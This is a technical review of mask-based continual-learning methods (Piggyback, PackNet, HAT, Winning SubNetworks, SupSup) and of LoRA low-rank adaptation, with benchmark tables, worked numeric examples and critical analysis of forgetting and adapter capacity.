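| Task | Piggyback | PackNet, birds first | Individual networks | PackNet, sketches first | New output layer only |
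|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 29.33 | 28.42 | 29.33 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 20.99 | 22.30 | 21.30 | 29.69 | 36.49 |
| Cars | 11.87 | 15.81 | 12.49 | 21.66 | 54.66 |
| Flowers | 7.19 | 10.33 | 7.35 | 10.25 | 20.01 |
| WikiArt | 29.91 | 32.80 | 29.84 | 31.48 | 49.53 |
| Sketch | 22.70 | 28.62 | 23.54 | 24.88 | 58.53 |

Piggyback's results don't depend on the order in which tasks are added, because each mask is trained separately on the same backbone. PackNet did 7.4 points worse on birds when that task moved from first to last, while its result on flowers, which came third in both orders, hardly changed. Piggyback also keeps the backbone's original ImageNet error, because it runs that task without a mask.

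A shortage of free weights cannot be the only reason for PackNet's higher errors. Even when birds or sketches came first, with half the network free, PackNet's error was higher than Piggyback's by 1.3 and 2.2 points respectively. One possible reason is that pruning had already slightly damaged PackNet's backbone. The two methods also used different optimisers, which could account for part of the gap.

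Piggyback's errors are slightly lower than those of individual networks on four of the five tasks. Mallya and colleagues think that restricting training to deleting weights reduces overfitting. But the margins are small, and the errors of individual networks vary between papers. Those for birds and cars were more than a point higher in the PackNet paper than in the Piggyback paper. It seems safer to conclude that Piggyback matches individual networks on VGG-16 than that it beats them.

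Piggyback has no advantage over PackNet when there is only one large task to add. On Places365, its error was 46.71%, compared with 46.64% for PackNet and 46.35% for a separate network. With one added task, Piggyback and PackNet both need one extra bit per weight.

Mallya and colleagues also tried a task in which the network labels every pixel of an image. They masked the VGG-16 backbone and trained the new final layers normally. The network scored 61.41 on the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 61.08 for full fine-tuning.

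### Deeper networks and batch normalisation

On the deeper ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, Piggyback falls behind individual networks on every task:

| Task | ResNet-50, Piggyback | ResNet-50, individual | DenseNet-121, Piggyback | DenseNet-121, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 18.41 | 17.17 | 19.50 | 18.08 |
| Cars | 10.38 | 8.17 | 10.87 | 8.64 |
| Flowers | 5.23 | 3.44 | 5.31 | 3.49 |
| WikiArt | 28.67 | 24.40 | 29.56 | 23.59 |
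| Sketch | 20.09 | 19.22 | 20.30 | 19.48 |

It still beats PackNet almost everywhere. The one exception is birds on DenseNet-121, where PackNet reached 19.26% when it learned them first.

Most of the gaps are about 1 to 2 points, but on WikiArt they are 4.3 and 6.0. Mallya and colleagues suspected that the batch-normalisation values, which Piggyback had kept from ImageNet training, were the cause. Switching weights off changes the size of a layer's activations, and paintings produce different activations from photographs. The stored averages and gains no longer fit, and the mismatch carries through each later layer. When they let each task learn its own values, the WikiArt error fell to 25.92% on ResNet-50 and 25.90% on DenseNet-121. This took about 1 MB of extra storage. On sketches the improvement was under 0.3 points.

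Depth seems to matter as well as batch normalisation. VGG-16 with fixed batch-normalisation layers had a WikiArt error of 27.50%, only 0.8 points above an individual network.

Mancini and colleagues confirmed the benefit in their own implementation on ResNet-50. Separate batch-normalisation values raised accuracy from 87.8% to 90.6% on cars, from 93.1% to 95.2% on flowers and from 72.5% to 74.1% on WikiArt. The individual networks were still more accurate, at 91.8%, 96.6% and 75.6%.

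### The Visual Decathlon

The Visual Decathlon is a public challenge with ten image tasks, on subjects including aircraft, handwritten characters, traffic signs and pedestrians. Each task is worth up to 1,000 points. A test error E earns 1,000 × (1 − E/E_max)² points, where E_max is twice the error of a network fine-tuned for that task alone. Errors above E_max earn nothing. Ten fine-tuned networks therefore get 250 points each, or 2,500 in total. The squaring rewards methods that do very well on a few tasks.

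Piggyback scored 2,838 with 1.28 times the parameters of a single network. The best earlier method, Deep Adaptation Networks, builds new filters as weighted sums of the old ones. It scored 2,851 with 2.17 times the parameters of a single network.

Piggyback's lead over fine-tuning comes from a single task. In Mancini and colleagues' breakdown, Piggyback scored 624 points on the pedestrian task, 374 more than the fine-tuned network, while its total lead is 338 points. Average accuracy is nearly the same for both, at 76.60% for Piggyback and 76.51% for fine-tuning.

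When Mancini and colleagues ran Piggyback themselves, they got nearly the same total score, 2,805, but different results on individual tasks. Accuracy on aircraft was 52.3% instead of 65.3%, while accuracy on traffic signs was 98.7% instead of 97.3%. The total appears reproducible, but individual task scores less so. Other methods have since scored higher. *Boosting Binary Masks for Multi-Domain Learning through Affine Transformations* (2021) lists CovNorm, which adds small adapters to the network and compresses them, at 3,713 points with 1.25 times the parameters.

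### What a mask can select

The masks for VGG-16 switched off 4.5% of the weights for flowers, 14% for birds, 17% for cars, 27% for sketches, 34% for WikiArt and 43% for Places365. The masks for birds and flowers hardly changed the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, and mostly switched off weights deeper in the network. The WikiArt mask also made some changes in the early layers.

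Mallya and colleagues read these percentages as a measure of how far a task lies from ImageNet, noting that the share seems to rise with the error of a network that trains only a new output layer. The match is loose, because cars and sketches both had higher errors than WikiArt on that measure but lost fewer weights. Ranking the tasks by number of training images, from 2,040 flowers to 1.8 million scenes, gives exactly the same order as ranking them by share of weights lost. The five smaller tasks all trained for 30 passes over their data, so a larger dataset also meant more updates in which scores could reach the threshold. The percentages also depend on the starting score and the threshold. They are therefore weak evidence of how much of the backbone a task needs to lose.

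Changing the backbone gives clearer evidence. Mallya and colleagues trained masks over three versions of ResNet-50: one trained on ImageNet, one trained on Places365, and one with random weights that nobody had trained. These are the resulting errors:

| Task | Random backbone | Places365 backbone | ImageNet backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 66.24 | 28.50 | 18.41 |
| Cars | 77.79 | 13.70 | 10.38 |
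| Flowers | 71.17 | 10.92 | 5.23 |
| WikiArt | 64.74 | 31.24 | 28.67 |
| Sketch | 43.75 | 23.17 | 20.09 |
| ImageNet | 71.48 | 32.56 | 23.84 |
| Places365 | 60.41 | 45.39 | 45.17 |

A mask over the ImageNet network classified scenes as well as a network trained on scenes from scratch (45.17% against 45.39%), but a mask over the scene network was almost 9 points worse on ImageNet than the network trained for it. Places365 has more photographs, but they all show scenes, whereas ImageNet includes animals, plants, vehicles and other objects. A mask can only select from features the backbone already computes, and variety in the training data seems to matter more here than quantity.

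However, a mask over random weights got the error on sketches down to 43.75%, compared with 99.6% for guessing among the 250 categories. That is better than training a new output layer on top of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which had an error of 49.14%. Since the random weights contained no knowledge of sketches, that knowledge must have come from training the mask and the new output layer. A mask for ResNet-50 has about 23 million bits, which is plenty of room to store it. On flowers, with far fewer training images, the same approach had an error of 71%.

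So a successful mask doesn't prove that the backbone already had the skill. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* uses masks to find the parts of a trained network responsible for particular functions, and it raises this problem with its own method. If masks can produce useful behaviour from random weights, a mask may be creating a function instead of locating one.

Deletion is also not the most effective use of a single bit. Mancini and colleagues replaced Piggyback's masked weights W ⊙ m with

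k₀W + k₁ + k₂m + k₃(W ⊙ m)

where the four k values are ordinary numbers, either fixed or learned for the task. Setting k₃ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives back Piggyback. Their simple version instead sets k₃ to 0, so it keeps every frozen weight and adds one of two constants to it, depending on the mask bit. The full version scored 3,497 on the Decathlon and the simple one 3,263, against 2,805 for their run of Piggyback. On ResNet-50, with separate batch normalisation in both cases, the simple version raised accuracy on cars from 90.6% to 91.5%. Part of Piggyback's shortfall on deep networks therefore comes from allowing only deletions.

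Other researchers have applied the method to other kinds of network. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) learns Piggyback-style masks for the linear layers of language models. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns a mask after ordinary fine-tuning, to find weights whose removal improves the model. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025), on models that handle both images and text, fixes in advance what share of the weights to switch off and uses the scores to choose which. But in *SLE-FNO* (2026), which tests Piggyback on Fourier neural operators (networks that learn to solve physical equations), thresholding the trained mask values to zeros and ones greatly reduced accuracy on new tasks.

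### Tasks that cannot help one another

Mallya and colleagues note as a drawback that added tasks cannot benefit from each other. Every mask starts from the same backbone with all weights on. If Piggyback has learned 200 kinds of bird and the next task is a new set of birds, the new mask still starts from the ImageNet features and cannot use anything the first bird mask learned.

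## Later mask methods: HAT, Winning SubNetworks and SupSup

PackNet requires pruning, Piggyback requires a pretrained network, and both need the task identity. Hard Attention to the Task (HAT) and Winning SubNetworks (WSN) learn weights and masks together, so they need neither a pruning step nor a pretrained network. Supermasks in Superposition (SupSup) learns masks over untrained random weights and can sometimes infer the task from the input alone.

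### HAT: masks on whole units

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, mask units instead of individual weights. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer or a filter in a convolutional one. For each task, HAT multiplies a layer's outputs h by a mask a:

a = σ(s · e)

h′ = a ⊙ h

Here e holds one trainable number per unit for that task, and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger factor s pushes the mask values closer to 0 or 1. If e is 0.5 for one unit and −0.5 for another, s = 1 gives mask values of 0.62 and 0.38, while s = 10 gives 0.993 and 0.007.

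When s is low, gradients reach e but the mask is far from binary. Raising s makes the mask almost binary but leaves little gradient for most units. HAT therefore increases s from near 0 to a maximum, usually 400, during each epoch, and uses the maximum at inference. Piggyback instead keeps a hard threshold and trains through it with the straight-through estimator.

After each task, HAT records the highest mask value that any task so far has given each unit. Call this Aᵢ for unit i. When the next task trains the weight from unit j to unit i in the following layer, HAT scales its gradient g:

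g′ᵢⱼ = [1 − min(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)] gᵢⱼ

If earlier tasks fully use both units that a weight connects, its gradient becomes 0 and the weight stays fixed. If they use only one, the weight can train freely, because an earlier task depends on the weight only if it uses both. If the units have values of 0.9 and 0.3, the weight gets 70% of its normal gradient.

The rule can also freeze weights that no task uses. If task 1 uses only unit i and task 2 uses only unit j, both recorded values are 1, so the weight between the two units stays fixed for task 3.

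To save room, HAT adds a penalty to the loss for using units that earlier tasks have left free, with no penalty for reusing units. It doesn't require choosing a pruning fraction for each task. The masks are small because they apply to units rather than individual weights. The network in the main experiment has 7.1 million weights but only 4,544 maskable units.

That experiment used eight image datasets, including faces, digits and traffic signs, in ten random orders. Serrà and colleagues measured a "forgetting ratio", which is 0 when the network does as well as one trained on all the tasks together, and −1 when it does no better than random guessing:

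| Method | After two tasks | After eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| PathNet | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| EWC | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Plain training | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| LwF | −0.14 | −0.80 |

Progressive networks add a new column of weights for each task and are designed so that they cannot forget. PathNet searches for a path through shared modules. Serrà and colleagues describe HAT's result after eight tasks as 45% less forgetting than progressive networks, the best alternative. Since progressive networks cannot forget, their score of −0.11 must come from learning the tasks less well. HAT's lead over them therefore reflects better use of the network's capacity, not better protection of old tasks. PackNet was not in this comparison.

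Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, found that a long sequence of tasks quickly fills a HAT network, leaving few weights that can still change. They replace the factor by which HAT scales each weight's gradient with r/(n + r). To find n, they count the earlier tasks that use each of the two units the weight connects, and take the smaller count. The value of r grows as unused units run short. With r = 0.1, a weight with n = 1 gets 9% of its gradient and one with n = 4 gets about 2%. At r = 1, those shares rise to 50% and 20%. This allows slight forgetting but raises average accuracy once the network is full.

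### Winning SubNetworks: choosing which old weights to reuse

Kang, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks*, return to masks on individual weights. WSN starts with random weights and gives each one a trainable score. For every batch of data, it switches on the weights with the top c% of scores in each layer, then updates both the scores and the weights. If M marks every weight that an earlier task's mask includes, the weight update is:

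θ ← θ − η (∂L/∂θ ⊙ (1 − M))

Here θ denotes the weights, η the learning rate and L the loss. As in PackNet, a new task can use weights from earlier tasks but cannot change them.

Suppose a WSN layer has four weights and each task uses two. Task 1 uses w1 and w3. If w3 and w4 get the highest scores for task 2, the network uses w3 at its frozen value, trains w4 and switches w1 off. PackNet would have made task 2 use both w1 and w3. Wołczyk and colleagues suspected that this forced reuse harmed later tasks on their robot arm. Even when every weight is frozen, WSN can select a new combination of them for a new task, much as Piggyback does.

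Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, compared WSN with PackNet and SupSup, averaging accuracy over five runs:

| Benchmark | Tasks | WSN | SupSup | PackNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image datasets | 5 | 93.41 | 93.28 | 92.81 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 10 | 96.41 | 96.31 | 96.37 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped by category | 20 | 61.79 | 61.70 | 58.78 |
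| TinyImageNet | 40 | 71.96 | 59.60 | 55.46 |
| Rotated handwritten characters | 100 | 87.28 | 58.14 | 30.70 |

None of the three methods forgot anything. WSN's advantage is large only on the two longest sequences. Kang and colleagues attribute the result on characters to shared features such as curves and straight lines, which a method without reuse has to relearn. This could explain SupSup's score but not PackNet's, because every PackNet task uses all the earlier weights. With 100 tasks, PackNet more likely ran out of free weights.

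The table shows WSN at its best setting of c for each benchmark. On TinyImageNet, the choice of c hardly affects the comparison with PackNet and SupSup, since all six settings beat both by more than 7 points. WSN's lead over other kinds of method is much smaller there. FS-DGPM, which doesn't use masks, reached 70.41%, although it lost about 2 points on earlier tasks.

WSN's best TinyImageNet model, in which each task uses 10% of the weights (c = 10%), needs 49% of the storage of one full network, including compressed masks. By the paper's formula, the masks account for about 27 percentage points of this, so all 40 tasks together use only about 21% of the weights. The paper reports 189% for PackNet, which seems too high. PackNet's labels for 40 tasks need six bits per weight, so its total should be at most 119%.

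Kang and colleagues also switched off the reused weights after training. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell most when the weights were in the first convolutional layer. So deleting an early task's weights would damage later tasks, as it would with PackNet.

### SupSup: masks over random weights

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) introduces SupSup, which leaves the weights random instead of training them as HAT and WSN do. It builds on earlier findings that a large random network contains smaller networks that perform well without any weight training. SupSup gives all the weights in a layer the same size and random signs, then learns one mask per task. Because a short random seed is enough to regenerate the weights, SupSup only has to store the seed, the masks and a few normalisation values.

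In their main test with known task identity, Wortsman and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each and used a ResNet-50:

| Method | Average accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 92.55% | 10,223 MB |
| SupSup, largest masks | 89.58% | 195 MB |
| SupSup, smallest masks | 86.37% | 66 MB |
| BatchE | 81.50% | 125 MB |

BatchE trains a network on the first task and then learns a small set of scaling factors for each later one. SupSup did better than BatchE without a trained backbone. Its tasks required choosing among ten classes, which is much easier than choosing among the 1,000 in ImageNet, where Piggyback had 71% error with random weights.

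SupSup can also use earlier tasks to improve accuracy on later ones. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.66%, about the same as separate networks (91.62%). *ImpressLearn* (2022) extends this idea by reusing the masks of a fixed set of earlier tasks to learn new ones.

### Working out the task from the input

If nobody says which task an input belongs to, SupSup mixes all its masks and looks for the one that would make the network most confident. With k masks, each starts with a coefficient αᵢ of 1/k, and the network computes

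p(α) = f(x, W ⊙ Σᵢ αᵢMᵢ)

where x is the input, W holds the random weights and p holds the class probabilities. Confidence is measured by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. SupSup computes how H changes with each αᵢ and picks the mask whose coefficient lowers it fastest.

Here is the calculation for a layer with two inputs and two classes:

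```
W = [  1  -1 ]    mask A = [ 1  0 ]    mask B = [ 1  1 ]    x = (2, 2)
    [ -1   1 ]             [ 1  0 ]             [ 1  1 ]

                   outputs     probabilities    entropy
mask A alone       (2, -2)     0.98, 0.02       0.09
mask B alone       (0, 0)      0.50, 0.50       0.69
half A, half B     (1, -1)     0.88, 0.12       0.37
```

SupSup needs only the last row. The gap between the two outputs is 4α_A, because mask B contributes nothing to it. With equal mask weights, the derivative of the entropy H is −0.84 with respect to α_A and 0 with respect to α_B. Raising α_A lowers H, so SupSup chooses mask A and runs the input again with that mask alone.

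Using the mixture to choose among 2,500 masks takes one forward and one backward pass, instead of 2,500 forward passes. With only two masks, trying each one would be just as easy. A slower version discards the worse half of the masks at each step until one remains.

Wortsman and colleagues tested this on 2,500 shuffled-digit tasks like those in the EWC experiment. Given one image and no task label, SupSup reached 93.45% accuracy, compared with 94.71% for separately trained networks. When task labels were also missing during training, SupSup added a new mask whenever no existing one stood out for new data, and final accuracy was 92.54%.

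Shuffled digits are a favourable test, though, because the shuffles are unrelated to one another. Serrà and colleagues had already warned that this benchmark can give misleading results, because many pixels are close to zero and the important weights are easy to separate. For digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, Wortsman and colleagues used the slower version and 128 images at a time to identify the task. Accuracy was 96.13%, compared with 98.01% for separate networks.

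The method also depends on spare outputs. The digit tasks need only ten outputs, but a larger network's average accuracy after 250 tasks was 57.03% with 25 outputs and 95.66% with 200. Training pushes the spare outputs down on each task's data. A wrong mask was not trained to do this for the new input, so the spare outputs help show that the mask is wrong.

Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that task inference fails when the network is too confident under the wrong mask. In the two-mask example, the calculation would be identical if the input belonged to task B, so SupSup would still choose mask A. *Powerpropagation* (2021) calls the reliance on well-calibrated confidence possibly naive, since networks are often overconfident on data unlike their training data.

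Later work trains the network to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) combines HAT and SupSup with CSI, a training method for detecting inputs from outside the training data, and picks the highest output across all tasks. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) uses the same combinations to remove the need for task identity. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) tests 20 such detectors with HAT and chooses the task whose model gives the input the highest familiarity score. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) still uses HAT to prevent forgetting in such a system.

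### Mask methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent image work still differs on whether to assume task identity. AdaHAT assumes it, while *SPARS* tests with and without it on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. SPARS objects to inferring the task because doing so adds a second stage of prediction and recovers information that the system isn't supposed to have. The first objection is valid because the second stage requires more computation, but the other is weak, since the system infers the task from the input alone. SPARS protects one set of important weights shared by all tasks, and classifies an image by comparing the network's features with the mean and spread of each class. It reports a 6% improvement over the strongest baselines on TinyImageNet without task identity, with more than 60% of the weights still available for future tasks.

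*Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) says that many methods developed for small image networks are hard to adapt to language models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) includes HAT and SupSup in its survey of continual learning for language models, but newer methods use masks differently.

*FGGM* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher information, as EWC does, to decide which weights of a language model may change. A binary gradient mask blocks updates to the other weights, and the finished model has no task mask to select. On TRACE, a benchmark of tasks that a language model learns in sequence, FGGM retained general abilities 9.6% better (in relative terms) than ordinary fine-tuning. It also beat MIGU, which selects weights by magnitude, by 4.4% on the benchmark's own tasks. *TRACE* (2026), a method that shares the benchmark's name, finds the weights to update by fine-tuning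 briefly on each task and seeing which ones move.

Other methods divide the added weights into small modules called experts. *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* (2025) learns a key for each task and uses it to select experts inside the model's attention layers. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SETA, which keeps some sparse experts for single tasks, shares others, and doesn't need to be told which task an input belongs to. SETA beat the strongest baseline on TRACE by 1.1 to 1.7 points. It lost 1.3 to 2.2 points on earlier tasks, compared with 4.6 to 6.3 for MoE-CL, another expert method, and 8 to 15 for other baselines built on low-rank adapters.

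SETA therefore still forgets a little, while PackNet and WSN avoid forgetting when they have the task identity. The main comparisons for FGGM and SETA are with fine-tuning, MIGU and adapter methods, so they don't show how well HAT, WSN or SupSup would work on the same language models.

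## LoRA: limiting a change to a low-rank matrix

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can change every weight in the matrices it adapts, without a mask, but the change to each matrix must be the product of two thin matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed the method in *LoRA* (2021) to save memory and storage by letting many tasks share one copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Later studies of whether LoRA also reduces forgetting have had mixed results.

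### Rank and the two thin matrices

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows it has that are independent, meaning that no row is a sum of multiples of the others. This matrix has rank 1:

```
[  1   2   3 ]     [  1 ]
[  2   4   6 ]  =  [  2 ]  x  [ 1  2  3 ]
[ -1  -2  -3 ]     [ -1 ]
```

Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so six numbers determine all nine entries. A matrix of rank 2 is the sum of two such products of a column and a row, and most 3 by 3 matrices need three.

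LoRA writes the fine-tuned matrix as

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here W₀ is the frozen pretrained matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has rank at most r. Before training, the user chooses r and α, a constant that scales the adapter's effect.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. If x is the layer's input and δy is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the gradients for the two factors are:

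δB = (α/r) δy (Ax)ᵀ

δA = (α/r) Bᵀ δy xᵀ

While B is zero, A's gradient is zero, so the first update changes only B. If A also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

Suppose W₀ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, A is (1, 1) and α/r is 1. The input (1, 1) gives the output (1, 1), but the correct output is (2, 0). With a squared-error loss, δy is (−2, 2) and the gradient for B is (−4, 4). One update with a learning rate of 0.125 sets B to (0.5, −0.5):

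```
W0 = [ 1  0 ]     BA = [  0.5   0.5 ]     W = [  1.5   0.5 ]
     [ 0  1 ]          [ -0.5  -0.5 ]         [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

The output is now (2, 0). All four weights of the layer have changed, although the update changed only two numbers.

### Size and merging

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. The adapter grows in proportion to its rank, reaching 12.5% of the matrix's size at rank 256 and 100% at rank 2,048. At 16 bits per number, the rank-16 adapter takes up 262 kB, an eighth as much as a Piggyback mask for the same matrix.

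For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted two matrices in each attention block, the part of a layer that combines information from different words. The file for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, so 100 tasks need about 354 GB, including the original model, instead of 35 TB. Training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, mainly because the optimiser keeps extra numbers only for the weights it trains.

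Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per input: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back, and N² to find the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the last part with a much smaller calculation for A and B. Despite needing less arithmetic, LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning in standard software, as Biderman, Portes and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024).

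After training, the user can merge the adapter into the model by adding (α/r)BA to W₀ and storing only the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting the same product restores W₀, apart from rounding errors, and the user can then add a different task's adapter. Unmerged adapters require a little extra computation, but one server can apply different adapters to different inputs in the same batch.

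Removing the adapter restores the pretrained model with nothing forgotten, but, as with Piggyback, the system needs the task identity to determine when to remove it. The forgetting experiments described below leave the adapter on to measure how much of the pretrained model's ability the adapted model keeps.

### Where the change can live

Each row of the change BA is a sum of A's rows, scaled by the entries in the same row of B. It therefore lies in the span of A's rows, the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. Similarly, each column of the change lies in the span of B's columns. In the 2 by 2 example, every row of the change is a multiple of (1, 1) and every column is a multiple of (0.5, −0.5). Unlike a gradient mask, LoRA can change every weight in the matrix, but it can't change them independently.

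This also determines which inputs the change affects. The adapter adds (α/r)B(Ax) to the layer's output, so the output stays the same when Ax = 0. In the example, the input (1, −1) still gives (1, −1), but (1, 0) now gives (1.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 0). With 4,096 inputs and rank 16, the unaffected inputs form a space of at least 4,080 dimensions. Even so, an input is unaffected only if it is at right angles to all 16 rows of A, and ordinary LoRA training does nothing to ensure this for inputs from earlier tasks.

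The matrices of rank at most r do not form a linear subspace, because adding two of them can give a matrix of higher rank:

```
[ 1  0 ]   [ 0  0 ]   [ 1  0 ]
[ 0  0 ] + [ 0  1 ] = [ 0  1 ]
 rank 1     rank 1     rank 2
```

Adding two rank-16 adapters can likewise give a change of rank 32.

If A is fixed and only B trains, the possible changes form a subspace, because B₁A + B₂A = (B₁ + B₂)A and c(BA) = (cB)A. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and an A with 16 independent rows, this subspace has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 dimensions. Fixing A also lets the designer choose before training which inputs the adapter will not affect, which helps keep the adapters for successive tasks separate.

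### What a low rank costs in learning

Hu and colleagues expected low ranks to work because they thought the weight change needed for a new task was close to low-rank. Their GPT-3 results supported this. When the model learned to turn questions into database queries, LoRA reached 74.0% accuracy with 37.7 million trainable weights, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning. When they adapted two matrices per attention block, raising the rank from 1 to 64 only changed accuracy from 73.4% to 73.5%. They didn't expect a small rank to suit every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the pretraining text.

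Biderman and colleagues chose harder tasks. They trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on programming and mathematics. One set of runs used up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw code or mathematical web pages. The other used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics, and repeated them up to 16 times. They tried ranks of 16, 64 and 256, adapted all the main weight matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. These are the best scores, on Python programming problems for code and on school word problems for mathematics:

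| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Raw mathematics | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Programming questions | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2% | 63.4% |

LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning on the large datasets. It matched full fine-tuning on the small ones, but needed a high rank to do so for programming. After four passes over the programming questions, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. For the mathematics questions, rank 64 was enough to match full fine-tuning, with a score of 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the mathematics questions, which are word problems in English, are closer to what the model saw in pretraining.

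Biderman and colleagues also measured how full fine-tuning on raw code changes the pretrained weights. They estimated the rank needed to capture 90% of the variance in that change, and it was 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks, even after only 0.25 billion tokens. This doesn't prove that the task needs a high rank, because adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar result. They accept that low-rank solutions may exist that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find.

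### How much an adapter can hold

To study how adapter size relates to dataset size, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with one pass over a dataset of instructions and one over a dataset of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters had nearly the same loss as full fine-tuning throughout training. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The lab concluded that LoRA matches full fine-tuning if it adapts every layer and has enough trainable weights to store the information to be learned from the data.

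According to the report, a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion weights, so as a rough estimate it could hold 1.4 billion bits. That is plenty for 73 million tokens of programming questions but far too little for 20 billion tokens of raw code. This fits the results for Llama-2-7B, a model of similar size.

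The estimate is less accurate at lower ranks. A rank-64 adapter should hold about 350 million bits, almost five times what the programming questions require, yet it scored 8 points below the best result for full fine-tuning. This is possibly because Thinking Machines Lab measured loss, while Biderman and colleagues counted working programs, and a small difference in loss may correspond to many more failed programs. The figure of 2 bits per weight also describes how much a network can store after very long training, which is weak evidence of how quickly it learns.

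Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, needs much less capacity. When the only feedback is whether an answer is right, each attempt provides about 1 bit of information. One of the lab's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits in total. Even a rank-1 adapter has 3 million weights, and it matched full fine-tuning in that experiment.

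The two groups agree that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and that adapting the fully connected layers helps more than adapting attention. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, attention-only adapters did worse than adapters in the fully connected layers even with the same number of trainable weights. The groups disagree about α. Biderman and colleagues found that α should be twice the rank, and at rank 256 a value of 512 did much better than 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab used 32 at all ranks and could not improve on it.

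Some tasks need very little capacity. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), raising the rank above 4 brought no benefit, and training adapters with 0.26% as many weights as the image model worked about as well as full fine-tuning. However, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that LoRA may lack the capacity to learn capabilities at the scale of pretraining.

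### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7%. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9%. After training on mathematics, the fully fine-tuned and rank-256 LoRA models hardly differed. The LoRA model scored 61.6% against 61.3% after raw text, and 56.7% against 55.9% after 16 passes over the questions. LoRA models with lower ranks generally forgot less but also learned less.

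A model that changes little will usually forget little, so a fair comparison of forgetting needs models that have learned the same amount. On the programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 did as well as full fine-tuning and forgot less. It also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting. But on raw mathematics, full fine-tuning reached much higher scores without forgetting more, and it had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting on the mathematics questions too. The paper's title is accurate for code, but the mathematics results support "learns less" better than "forgets less".

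Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence for LoRA in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equal accuracy, but LoRA lost less of the model's ability to predict its pretraining text. So learning the new task less well cannot fully explain why LoRA forgets less.

### Intruder dimensions

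Shuttleworth and colleagues then looked for the source of the remaining forgetting. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with its own directions and a size, its singular value. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the largest pieces of the pretrained matrices. LoRA added large pieces with directions unlike those of any original piece. They called these new pieces intruder dimensions.

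A direction counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every pretrained direction is below a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A new direction can have low similarity to all the pretrained directions because there are so many of them. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 pretrained directions has a similarity of 1/64 with each.

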